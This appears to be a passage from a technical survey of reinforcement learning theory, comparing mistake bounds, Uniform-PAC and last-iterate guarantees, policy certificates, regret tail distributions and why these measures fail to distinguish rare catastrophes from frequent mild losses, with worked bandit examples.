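Successive elimination achieves this rate, up to logarithms, in problems with one state and one step, which theorists call bandit problems. The agent tries its $A$ actions in turn. Around an action's observed average after $n$ tries it puts a margin of

$$w(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4An^2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is wide enough to hold for all actions and all $n$ at once with probability $1-\delta$. When the top of one action's interval falls below the bottom of another's, the agent discards the first action and never tries it again.

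If the margins hold, the agent never discards the best action, because the top of its interval stays above its true average and the bottom of every other interval stays below it. An action that earns $g$ less than the best one goes as soon as $4w(n) < g$, if not before. After $k$ episodes, therefore, only actions with small gaps are left. Liu and colleagues calculate that

$$\Delta_k \le \sqrt{\frac{14A\ln(4Ak^2/\delta)}{k}}.$$

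With two actions and $\delta=0.05$, this limit falls below 0.5 after about 2,300 episodes and reaches 0.03 after a million. The guarantee also holds for a version that works in phases, for actions described by $d$ features, and for algorithms designed for rewards chosen by an adversary, provided an elimination step is added to those algorithms.

### The last mistake of an optimistic learner

UCB, the bandit algorithm from which UCBVI takes its name, can't satisfy any shrinking limit, because it retries every action forever.

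The harder case is lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm named after the law of the iterated logarithm. Its width after $n$ tries,

$$U(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln\max\{n,e\} + \ln(6/\delta)}{n}},$$

doesn't grow while the agent avoids an action. The algorithm is Uniform-PAC, and it eventually gives up every suboptimal action. The question is when.

Suppose two actions have fixed, noiseless rewards, and one reward is $g$ lower than the other. The agent tries the worse action whenever that action's width exceeds the better action's width by at least $g$. Repeating the better action shrinks its width towards zero, so the agent eventually tries the worse action again if the worse action's width is above $g$. If that width is only just above $g$, the better action's width must first become tiny, which takes a very long time.

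Take $\delta=0.05$ and $g = 0.50769$. The width after 23 tries is 0.50778, which exceeds $g$ by less than 0.0001. lil'UCB makes its 23rd try of the worse action at around episode 61,000 and its 24th and last at around episode one billion, losing about half the maximum reward each time. Successive elimination tries the same action 113 times, all within the first 226 episodes. lil'UCB loses about 12 in total and successive elimination about 57, so lil'UCB has lower regret and fewer bad episodes, even though its last bad episode comes around a billion episodes later.

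Liu and colleagues prove that, for every sufficiently small $g$, the last mistake comes after at least about $1/g^4$ episodes. The agent abandons the worse action after about $1/g^2$ tries, up to logarithms. One more try shrinks that action's width by at most about $g^2$, so at the last try the width exceeds $g$ by no more than that. The better action's width must be smaller than this excess, which requires at least about $1/g^4$ tries. The gap at a late episode $k$ can therefore be of order $k^{-1/4}$, far above the $k^{-1/2}$ that elimination achieves. For $g=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last mistake comes after at least 1.7 billion episodes by their formula, whereas successive elimination discards the action by about episode 10 million, even with noisy rewards.

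They leave open whether lil'UCB satisfies a limit that shrinks more slowly. The example with 23 tries shows that it satisfies no such limit in every environment, because the 24th try comes arbitrarily late as $g$ approaches $U(23)$ from below. Allowing for a failure probability doesn't change this, since every width holds when rewards are noiseless. Liu and colleagues note that their lower bound covers all optimistic algorithms with widths of a similar form, and UBEV's widths have that form.

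Elimination has more bad episodes early on because it keeps trying a doubtful action as often as a promising one until it can discard it. According to Liu and colleagues, optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first, but higher regret later if they never stop exploring. They suggest working out where the two regret curves cross before choosing an algorithm for a high-stakes use.

### Finite environments

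With many states and steps, the agent has to rule out whole policies, and there are $A^{SH}$ deterministic ones. The running example has $5^{100}$, or about $8\times10^{69}$, so the guarantee would be worthless if the agent had to try each of them.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by learning one model that serves for all policies. Their algorithm works in phases. Within a phase, the agent ignores the real rewards and rewards itself for visiting states and actions about which it is uncertain, but it plays only policies that it hasn't discarded yet. At the end of the phase, it uses the estimated transitions and the known rewards to calculate the value of every remaining policy, and discards those that are clearly worse than the best. Because the policies share their data, the guarantee depends only on the logarithm of their number, which is 161 in the running example. The result is

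$$F(\delta,k) = c\,\sqrt{\frac{S^3AH^5}{k}}\;\ln\frac{kSAH}{\delta}$$

with an unspecified constant $c$.

For the running example with $c=1$, this limit falls below 10, the largest possible gap, after about 5 billion episodes and reaches 1 after about 660 billion. The implied regret is $SH=100$ times $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm also has to list every remaining policy, which no computer can do for $8\times10^{69}$ of them, so the theorem shows only that the guarantee is possible. Liu and colleagues suggest discarding single actions instead of whole policies, but they don't have an algorithm that does this for finite environments.

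### Later results on the latest policy

More recent work uses the term "last iterate" for several weaker statements. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2025) studies a bandit algorithm that chooses its actions at random and also works when an adversary chooses the rewards. The algorithm's expected gap in episode $k$ is at most a constant divided by $k$. This bound shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is possible because the constant depends on the environment. The constant contains the smallest action gap to the power of minus eight. For two actions, it is an unspecified factor times about 30,000 if the gap is 0.5, or about 12 billion if the gap is 0.1.

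The result is an average over runs, so it doesn't limit how late the last mistake can come in any single run. When there is a single best action, Zhan and colleagues also prove that the rate can't be faster than $1/k$. The probabilities of a mistake then add up to something like $\log T$, so the expected number of mistakes grows without limit, although mistakes become less and less likely.

Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, show that in environments that never reset, the latest policy is with high probability within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, provided that some optimal policy explores the environment well enough. This bounds the gap for the latest policy but not for the policies played before it, so the result is closer to policy identification. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games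 with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives a high-probability result for two-player games, and *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers problems with safety constraints.

Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that the guarantee of Liu and colleagues still allows a fixed share of runs to fail. They bound the expected number of bad episodes instead, and show that if that number is finite at every level, the gap tends to zero in almost every run. Like Uniform-PAC, this doesn't give a time by which the bad episodes will have ended. The gap of a randomised policy is also an average over the actions it may choose. If a policy takes an action with a gap of 1 once in a hundred times, and a best action otherwise, its gap is 0.01, so at level 0.05 the episode isn't bad even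 when the agent takes the worse action.

### A warning before each episode

The agent can't observe the gap, but an optimistic learner already has most of what it needs to estimate how large the gap might be. The algorithm in *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) outputs an upper bound on its gap and an interval for the policy's expected return before every episode.

Their algorithm for finite environments, ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), makes two calculations with the same model. The first is the usual optimistic planning, which chooses the policy $\pi_k$ and gives a value $\hat\rho_k$ that is at least $\rho^\star$. The second works backwards through the episode again, but follows $\pi_k$ and subtracts the confidence widths instead of adding them. This gives a pessimistic value $\check\rho_k$, which is at most what $\pi_k$ really earns on average.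 If the widths hold, then

$$\Delta_k = \rho^\star - \rho^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \hat\rho_k - \check\rho_k = u_k,$$

and $u_k$ is the certificate. BPI-UCRL uses a similar difference to decide when to stop. Here the agent never stops, and the user sees the number every time.

The pessimistic value is harder to justify. Unlike the fixed optimal policy, $\pi_k$ depends on the data used to evaluate it, so the usual margins for an average don't apply. A safe remedy is to allow for the worst error in all transition probabilities together, which widens the margins by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$. ORLC instead puts a margin around the value of the optimal policy, then subtracts a correction for how far $\pi_k$ may fall short of it. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values at the next step bounds this correction and shrinks as the agent learns.

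An algorithm could trivially announce $u_k = H$ every time, so the definition also limits the size of the certificates. If the transition law is the same at every step, the number of episodes with $u_k > \varepsilon$ in an unlimited run is, for all $\varepsilon$ at once, at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon},$$

and the sum of the certificates over $T$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^2T} + S^2AH^3$, both up to logarithms. In the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 505,000 warnings at level 1, and an average certificate of 0.012 over the first 100 million episodes. Since a bad episode always has a certificate above $\varepsilon$, the limit on warnings is also a limit on bad episodes, and the algorithm is Uniform-PAC. The theorem doesn't limit how late a warning can come.

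Dann, Li and colleagues also give an algorithm for environments that change with an observed context, such as a patient's background. Its certificates sum to order $\sqrt{T}$, but the warnings may never stop. In an example with two alternating contexts, certificates of at least $\varepsilon$ occur infinitely often because the widths have the same flaw as UCB's.

### How good are the warnings?

The second algorithm was tested in a simulated environment with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps. After two million episodes, contexts that had been rare were made much more common. The true gap and the certificate both jumped, and their correlation over all four million episodes was 0.94.

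In a simpler test with one state and one step, the correlation was 0.88. When the certificate exceeded 0.2, the policy was more than 0.2 from optimal in just over 42% of cases, so more than half of the warnings were false alarms. The certificate is an upper limit for the worst environment that fits the data, so it errs towards false alarms and can miss a bad episode only if the confidence widths fail.

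Dann, Li and colleagues ran ORLC on a bandit problem with 100 actions and no context to test whether the certificates only measure how unfamiliar the context is. The agent's performance dropped occasionally as it retried poor actions, and the certificates rose beforehand. These results come from simulations where the model's assumptions hold exactly, and the published plots show individual runs.

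### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

An older approach gives a yes-or-no warning. Li, Littman and colleagues (2011), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a "KWIK" learner that receives one input at a time and must either predict the output to within $\varepsilon$ or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it observes the output and can learn from it. With probability $1-\delta$, all its predictions must be accurate and it must answer "I don't know" fewer times than a fixed limit. They designed the framework for problems such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's own choices determine which examples it sees.

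A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" many times. Suppose one of 1,024 known rules is correct and each predicts yes or no. A learner that may make mistakes can follow the majority of the rules that still fit the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A KWIK learner must never be wrong, so it can predict only when all the remaining rules agree. Each "I don't know" may eliminate just one rule, so the learner may have to say it 1,023 times.

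R-MAX works on the same principle. Its model outputs "I don't know" for every unknown pair, and the 500 pairs of the running example, with 1.3 million visits each, allow 650 million such outputs. Dann, Li and colleagues regard certificates as a generalisation of KWIK. A KWIK learner indicates only whether it meets one accuracy that the user chose in advance, while a certificate is a number that the user can compare with any threshold, including a different one for each patient.

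### Acting on a warning

When a certificate is high, the user can let a human expert take over the episode, use an established policy or, in a commercial service, charge the customer less. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the desired tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise.

Before the first episode the certificate is about $H$, so a strict rule would block that episode and, because no new data would arrive, every later one. An expert who takes over supplies data only about the states and actions the expert visits, which may not be the ones the agent is uncertain about. The theorems limit the number of warnings for an agent that plays its policy in every episode, even after a warning. A user who wants that limit has to accept the risky episodes or run them in a simulator.

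A low certificate means only that the policy is close to the best one available, which may itself be poor, so a clinic that needs a minimum outcome should look at the interval for the return instead. Both the certificate and the interval refer to expected return. Dann, Li and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately predict the total reward of one episode in a random environment, and they leave certificates for the worst outcomes to future work. A policy that matches the best one except that it loses all 10 units of reward once in a thousand episodes has a gap of 0.01, and its certificate can be almost as low.

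## What can happen in the runs where the guarantee fails?

Mistake bounds, Uniform-PAC counts, last-iterate limits and certificates all hold with probability $1-\delta$. In the remaining runs, they allow every episode to be as bad as the environment permits. If a hundred hospitals each train their own learner with $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee allows about five of them to give every patient the worst treatment indefinitely.

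Part (d) of Theorem 2 by Dann and colleagues uses a learner that in effect tosses a biased coin before its first episode. With probability $\delta$ it plays a policy of gap $\varepsilon$ in every episode, and otherwise it always plays an optimal policy. Since a share $1-\delta$ of its runs have no regret at all, it satisfies any high-probability regret bound. It is also Uniform-PAC and satisfies the uniform last-iterate guarantee. But its expected regret is

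$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = \delta\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. With $\delta=0.05$ and the worst possible gap of 10, this learner reaches the full 500,000 that failed runs can add in a million episodes.

Nobody would build this learner. A milder form of the problem, however, affects every learner that stops making mistakes.

### Giving up an action

Suppose an agent knows that action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.7 in another, and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It tries action 2 a hundred times. If at least 60 of those tries give a reward of 1, it takes action 2 forever, and otherwise it takes action 1 forever.

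In the first environment, the agent correctly returns to action 1 in 97% of runs, with 100 bad episodes. In the second, it wrongly gives up action 2 in about one run in 80. The agent therefore has a mistake bound of 100 in both environments with $\delta=0.05$. But in the second environment, the agent loses 0.1 per episode forever in the runs where it gives up action 2, so expected regret keeps growing by 0.00125 per episode.

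More tries make this error rarer but can't rule it out. Dann and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that no algorithm can have both a finite mistake bound at small $\varepsilon$ and expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in every two-armed bandit (a bandit problem with two actions). The proof uses two environments like those above. Action 1 gives a reward with probability $\tfrac12+g$ in both, and action 2 gives a reward with probability $\tfrac12$ in the first and $\tfrac12+2g$ in the second.

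The two environments differ only in the rewards of action 2. A failure of action 2 has probability $\tfrac12$ in the first and $\tfrac12-2g$ in the second, so each failure multiplies the relative likelihood of the second environment by $1-4g$. A success increases it. Any history with at most $N$ tries of action 2 is therefore at least $(1-4g)^N$ times as likely in the second environment as in the first. If the agent stops within $N$ tries with probability $p$ in the first environment, then in the second

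$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at most } N \text{ tries}) \ge p\,(1-4g)^N, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R(T)] \ge p\,(1-4g)^N\,g\,(T-N).$$

With $g=0.1$ and $N=100$, the factor $(1-4g)^N$ is about $10^{-22}$, far below the example's one in 80, because the proof allows for a hundred failures in a row. But the factor is still positive, and the regret grows linearly.

To avoid this, the agent must try the worse action infinitely often in almost every run, which violates the mistake bound. UBEV and successive elimination permanently stop trying bad actions in most runs, so with a fixed $\delta$ they have linear expected regret in some environments.

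The proof counts how often the agent takes an action, so the finite expected counts that Sukenik and Merlis study remain possible for randomised policies. Suppose an agent picks an action at random with probability $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$, and otherwise takes the action with the higher observed average. It keeps collecting data on both actions, so the chance that the worse action has the higher average shrinks exponentially in $\sqrt{k}$. The expected number of policies with a gap above $\varepsilon$ is then finite, and expected regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, although the agent never stops taking the worse action occasionally.

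### Choosing $\delta$ for a run of known length

Failed runs add at most $\delta HT$ to the expected regret. A user who knows $T$ can set $\delta=1/T$, which reduces this to $H$, or 10 in the running example, but the agent then needs wider margins. For a million episodes, the logarithm in the published bound for UCBVI-BF rises from 26.9 to 37.8, which makes the leading term 40% larger.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each $T$ has a different learner. If a Uniform-PAC learner with $\delta$ fixed at one in a million keeps running, failed runs may add 10,000 to its expected regret by episode one billion, and 10 million by episode one trillion. Lowering $\delta$ along the way makes the learner return to actions it had given up, just as restarting UCBVI with a larger $T$ does.

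The choice $\delta=1/T$ makes the expected loss from failed runs small, but the loss in a failed run can still be very large. The extra 10 units of expected loss may come from a one-in-a-million chance of losing all 10 million. One needs the whole distribution of regret to find out how likely large losses are.

### How an unlucky start ruins a run

In a two-armed bandit, regret is the gap $g$ times the number of rounds in which the agent takes the worse action. The distribution of regret therefore also gives the distribution of the number of bad rounds.

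*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) studies algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret for a known family of reward distributions. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, such an algorithm takes the worse action about $2\ln T/g^2$ times. With $g=0.5$ and a million rounds, that is about 111 bad rounds and a regret of 55. Regret in typical runs varies with a standard deviation of 21. If the bell curve described the whole distribution, a regret of 1,000 would practically never happen, because it is 45 standard deviations above the average.

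But Fan and Glynn prove that for these algorithms

$$\mathbb{P}(R(T)>x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for all $x$ from any fixed power of $T$ below 1 up to a fixed share of $T$. The sign $\approx$ means that the exponents agree in long runs, and the actual probability can differ from $1/x$ by a large factor.

When the guarantee fails, the usual cause is bad luck with the better action at the start. Suppose the agent adds a width of $\sqrt{2\ln k/n}$ to the observed average of an action it has tried $n$ times by round $k$. The better action's average reward is 0.5 higher than the worse action's, but its first try returns a reward 4.4 below its own average, and so 3.9 below the worse action's average. The chance of such a low first reward is about one in 185,000. The width after one try reaches 3.9 only at about round 2,000. Until then the agent takes the worse action and loses an average of 0.5 per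 round, or about 1,000 in total.

If an action's first reward is 5.76 below average, the agent avoids that action for about a million rounds and loses about 500,000 in reward. The chance of this is one in 240 million. The loss is 500 times as large as a loss of about 1,000, but only about 1,300 times less likely.

Several low rewards can have the same effect. If the better action appears to be worse than the other by $d$, the agent tries it only about $n=2\ln T/d^2$ times in $T$ rounds. The probability that $n$ rewards average $g+d$ below their true mean is about

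$$\exp\Big(-\frac{n(g+d)^2}{2}\Big) = T^{-(1+g/d)^2}.$$

The exponent approaches $-1$ as $d$ grows, so a ruined run most likely results from a few extremely low rewards rather than many slightly low ones.

Overrating the worse action is much less dangerous because the agent keeps taking it and collecting data about it. To stay misled for most of the run, the agent would need good luck in a fixed share of all $T$ rounds, and the probability of that falls exponentially in $T$. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with large regret, the observed averages of the worse actions are close to their true values.

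Expected regret is of order $\log T$, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of $T$ is at most of order $\log T/T$. For algorithms with the lowest expected regret, the probability is close to this bound.

The exact $1/x$ law needs a condition that holds for normal and most other continuous families of rewards but fails for rewards of 0 or 1. If the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the tail of KL-UCB, a standard algorithm of this kind, falls like $x^{-1.31}$, and the exponent approaches $-1$ as the two probabilities get closer. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, show that the condition also fails for the class of all rewards within fixed limits. They prove upper bounds on the tail for this class and several others. When rewards take finitely many values, their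 bound matches the lower bound of Fan and Glynn.

A wrong assumption about the noise can make the tail heavier. If the true variance of normal rewards is twice what the algorithm assumes, the tail falls only like $x^{-1/2}$, and expected regret grows nearly as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. If half of each reward's deviation from the average carries over to the next reward of the same action, the tail falls no faster than $x^{-1/3}$, even if the algorithm assumes the right variance.

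### The price of a lighter tail

The simplest remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the squared width by $1+b$ makes the tail $x^{-(1+b)}$ or lighter and multiplies the expected regret by $1+b$. They also prove that no algorithm can get this tail in every environment with lower expected regret. With $b=1$, the million-round example has about 221 bad rounds instead of 111. A single first reward must now be 7.9 standard deviations below average to ruin the whole run, so the probability of this happening falls from one in 240 million to about $10^{-15}$. Expected regret also stays logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

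Another remedy forces the learner to retry neglected actions on a schedule. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) analyses a learner that takes the least-tried action whenever its count falls below a slowly growing target. Between these forced tries, the learner takes the action that looks best, with an optional optimistic correction based on reweighting the rewards it has seen. It needs no information about the scale of the rewards.

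If the target grows slightly faster than $\log k$, the probability of large losses falls faster than any fixed power of $1/x$. For example, a target of $(\ln k)^2$ requires about 191 tries after a million rounds. The agent is misled for most of the run only if the average of about 191 rewards falls 0.5 below its true value, which has a probability of about $\exp(-191\times 0.5^2/2)$, or 4 in 100 billion. The forced tries add about 95 to the regret. Gupta and colleagues prove that this rate of decay is the best possible for the expected regret they allow.

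Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, aim for tails that fall exponentially in a power of $T$. They prove that this is impossible if expected regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ in each fixed environment. But it is possible together with the best worst-case rate, $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. They replace the usual width with a larger one:

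$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta\ln T}{n}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\sqrt{\eta T\ln T}}{n},$$

for noise with standard deviation 1 and a constant $\eta$. The new width is very large at first, but it shrinks faster.

Successive elimination shows why this helps. Write the new width as $C/n$. The agent wrongly discards the better of two actions after $n$ tries of each only if noise shifts the difference between their averages by more than $2C/n+g$. The probability is at most

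$$\exp\Big(-\frac{n}{4}\Big(\frac{2C}{n}+g\Big)^2\Big) \le e^{-2Cg},$$

because $(a+b)^2\ge 4ab$. Since $C$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, the probability falls exponentially in $\sqrt{T}$ whatever $n$ is. With the usual width, the same calculation gives only $T^{-\eta}$, a power of $T$.

The new width greatly increases regret in an easy problem. With $\eta=4$, a million rounds and $g=0.5$, an agent using the usual width discards the worse action after trying it about 880 times, for a regret of 440. With the new width, it tries the action about 30,000 times, for a regret of 15,000. So the agent has many more bad rounds in an ordinary run, but the chance of a run in which nearly every round is bad becomes extremely small. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the best worst-case rate can make the tail shrink at a faster exponential rate.

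*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) studies compromises between these extremes, in which expected regret in a fixed environment may grow as $T^\beta$, up to logarithms. The lowest achievable probability that regret exceeds $x$ is then about $e^{-T^\beta}$ if the agent knows $T$ in advance, but only about $e^{-x^\beta}$ if it doesn't. For $\beta=1/4$, a million rounds and a regret of 1,000, these probabilities are about $10^{-14}$ and 0.004, ignoring constants and logarithms.

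### Tail bounds for episodes of several steps

For longer episodes, any limit on the tail of regret also limits the tail of the count. Since $N_\varepsilon(T)\le R(T)/\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(N_\varepsilon(T) > x/\varepsilon\big) \le \mathbb{P}\big(R(T) > x\big).$$

Khodadadian and Moharrami prove such limits for a version of UCBVI in which a power $T^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, takes the place of the logarithm in the confidence width. Up to constants and logarithms,

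$$\mathbb{P}(R(T)\ge x) \le \begin{cases} \exp\big(-x^2/(H^3T)\big) & \text{for } x \text{ up to } H^{3/2}T^{(1+\alpha)/2},\\ \exp(-T^\alpha) & \text{for larger } x,\end{cases}$$

once $x$ exceeds a baseline of order $H^3SA(S+T^\alpha)/g_{\min}$, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest positive action gap.

The first line describes random variation in runs where the confidence widths hold. The second is the probability that they fail, which doesn't depend on $x$ because the proof bounds regret in a failed run only by $HT$. If the width uses the current episode number instead of $T$, the second line becomes $\exp(-(x/H)^\alpha)$. A larger $\alpha$ makes failure less likely but raises the baseline, which also bounds the expected regret. Khodadadian and Moharrami prove similar bounds for Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions without a model of the environment.

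The constants again make the bound useless for runs of realistic length. In the running example with $\alpha=1/2$, $g_{\min}=0.5$ and the remaining tuning constant set to 1, the baseline after a million episodes is 12.8 billion, while regret can't exceed 10 million. The baseline drops below the maximum possible regret only after about 1.6 trillion episodes. (The paper's outline of the proof has $H^6$ where the theorem has $H^3$, which would push this point much further out.)

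Bongole and colleagues take the average regret over the worst share $q$ of runs. This measure, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), includes the failed runs and how much they lose. If regret exceeds $B$ with probability at most $\delta$, the average over the worst share $q$ is at most

$$B + \frac{HT\delta}{q}.$$

With $q=1$ and $\delta=1/T$, the second term is the extra $H$ calculated above. For the worst 5% of million-episode runs, choosing $\delta=5\times10^{-9}$ reduces this term to 1. The logarithm in the UCBVI-BF bound is then 43, so the leading term is 60% larger than at $\delta=0.05$. This upper bound holds in every environment.

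Their lower bound, which also averages over a random choice of environment, rises from 5,200 for the worst 5% of cases to 10,200 for the worst 0.05%, again for five actions, ten steps and a million episodes. As $q$ shrinks, the leading term of the upper bound grows with $\log(1/q)$ and the lower bound grows with $\sqrt{\log(1/q)}$, a difference that Bongole and colleagues do not resolve.

Both papers on episodic learning bound the total regret of a run, not the outcome of any one episode. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026), by contrast, applies CVaR to the return of a single episode.

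## Why do these measures not tell a rare catastrophe from a frequent mild loss?

Dann and colleagues motivate Uniform-PAC with an example from medicine. A learner that assigns drugs to patients may cause infrequent severe complications or frequent minor side effects, and a useful measure should distinguish the two. Regret doesn't, because it adds all the losses together. If, as in their example, severe complications correspond to a few large gaps and minor side effects to many small ones, Uniform-PAC does distinguish them, because it has a separate limit for each size of gap.

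But a gap measures a policy's expected loss rather than the outcome for a particular patient, so gaps correspond to complications only when the treatment harms nearly everyone who gets it. If a drug causes a severe complication in one patient in a thousand, every patient who takes it has an episode with a small gap, just as they would if the drug had a minor side effect.

### Two policies with the same gap

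Suppose the best policy in the running example earns the full 10 units in every episode. A mildly worse policy earns 9.99 every time. A risky policy earns 10 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and nothing in the other one, which is a catastrophe. Both have an expected return of 9.99, so both have a gap of 0.01. If one learner plays the mild policy for a million episodes and another plays the risky one, the results are:

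| A million episodes | Mild policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad episodes at level 0.005 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bad episodes at level 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected catastrophes | 0 | 1,000 |

The counts also agree at every other level. Dann and colleagues describe regret, PAC and Uniform-PAC as functions of the distribution of the sequence of gaps, so two learners with the same gaps get the same result under each measure. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' uniform last-iterate guarantee, whose gap is also a difference between expected rewards.

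Calculating regret from the rewards the agent actually collected hardly helps. For the risky policy, total regret then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 316, around the same average of 10,000. Someone who saw only the total couldn't tell whether it came from a million small losses or a thousand large ones.

Some algorithms also fail to distinguish the two cases. The margins of successive elimination, for example, depend only on the number of tries and the range of rewards. Suppose it must choose between the best action and one with a gap of 0.01, where rewards range from 0 to 10 and $\delta=0.05$. If the margins hold, it discards the worse action within about 356 million tries. The total loss is up to 3.6 million units of reward whether that action is mild or risky, but the mild action loses a hundredth of a unit at a time, while the risky one causes up to 356,000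 catastrophes.

### How shrinking gaps permit endless catastrophes

In an unlimited run, the consequences are worse. What follows is a derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy of episode $k$ causes a catastrophe, and $M$ the cost of one. Suppose the best policy never causes a catastrophe and the agent's policies are otherwise just as good. The whole gap is then catastrophe risk, $\Delta_k = Mp_k$, and the expected number of catastrophes in the first $T$ episodes is

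$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Delta_k = \frac{R(T)}{M}.$$

A Uniform-PAC count of $C/\varepsilon^2$ permits a gap of $\sqrt{C/k}$ in every episode $k$, because such a gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ only while $k < C/\varepsilon^2$. Adding up these gaps gives

$$\text{expected catastrophes by episode } T \;\approx\; \frac{2\sqrt{CT}}{M},$$

which grows without limit. A small correction applies at the start of the run, where $\sqrt{C/k}$ would exceed the largest possible gap. The next table includes it, for $C=10^6$ and $M=H=10$.

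| Episodes | Gap in the last episode | Catastrophe risk in the last episode | Expected catastrophes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1 | 10% | 190,000 |
| $10^8$ | 0.1 | 1% | 1.99 million |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.01 | 0.1% | 20 million |

Severely bad policies, those with a gap above 1, occur only in the first million episodes, so there are finitely many of them, as guaranteed. But 99% of the catastrophes in the first ten billion episodes happen after the first million, under policies that don't count as bad at level 1. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many catastrophes occur with probability 1.

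This can't go on forever in a finite environment if the agent plays only deterministic policies, because its suboptimal episodes then run out. The number of catastrophes before that point can still be enormous, and it is larger for rarer catastrophes. A policy with catastrophe risk $p$ has a gap of $Mp$, so the count permits it in about $C/(Mp)^2$ episodes. The expected number of catastrophes in those episodes is

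$$p\cdot\frac{C}{(Mp)^2} = \frac{C}{M^2p}.$$

With the same $C$ and $M$, the guarantee allows 10,000 catastrophes if the policy causes one in every episode, but 10 million if it causes one in every thousand episodes. At one in a million, it allows 10 billion, spread over $10^{16}$ episodes. The number rises because a smaller risk takes more episodes to detect, and the guarantee allows the agent as many as it needs.

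An agent that explores at random may never stop causing catastrophes, even in a finite environment. Suppose one of two actions always causes a catastrophe and the other never does. In episode $k$, the agent described earlier picks an action at random with probability $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it takes the dangerous one with probability at least $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. This adds up to at least about 1,000 expected catastrophes in a million episodes and 10,000 in a hundred million, even though the gap of its policy shrinks towards zero.

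A last-iterate limit of $\sqrt{C/k}$ permits the same sequence of gaps and hence the same catastrophes. In an easier environment the gaps may shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$, but that alone doesn't bound the expected number of catastrophes. If the gap in episode $k$ is $10/k$, the expected number is about 14 after a million episodes and 19 after a hundred million, and it keeps growing. If the gap is $10/k^2$, the expected number never exceeds 1.65. It stays bounded only if the gaps have a finite sum, which means that total regret must stay below a fixed limit.

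### Why a larger penalty doesn't tighten the guarantee

Penalizing catastrophes more heavily helps only until a catastrophe is the largest possible loss. If a catastrophe reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the worst ordinary failure reduces it by 10, then raising the catastrophe penalty to 10 reduces $2\sqrt{CT}/M$ by a factor of ten. Raising it further doesn't help, because the bounds scale with the range of rewards.

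Dann and colleagues assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer multiplies the cost of a catastrophe by $\lambda$, so that the range of possible returns grows from $H$ to $\lambda H$. To use the theorem, one has to divide all rewards by $\lambda$. The theorem then limits the number of rescaled gaps above $\varepsilon/\lambda$, and in the designer's units this becomes

$$N_\varepsilon \le \frac{C}{(\varepsilon/\lambda)^2} = \frac{\lambda^2 C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

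At the worst possible gap, $\varepsilon = \lambda H$, the $\lambda$ cancels and the limit is still $C/H^2$. Likewise, a regret bound grows from $c\sqrt{T}$ to $\lambda c\sqrt{T}$, but it still permits at most $c\sqrt{T}/H$ worst-possible episodes.

With $C=10^6$, $H=10$ and a best policy that never causes a catastrophe, the count permits these numbers of episodes over an unlimited run:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Catastrophe certain | Gap from catastrophe risk above 1% | Ordinary loss above 1 |
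|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10 billion |

The penalty leaves the limits on catastrophes unchanged but weakens the limit on ordinary losses. With a very large penalty, ordinary rewards become negligible after rescaling, and the problem becomes finding the policy with the lowest chance of a catastrophe. The agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them, and the theorem's limit on the number of tries stays the same.

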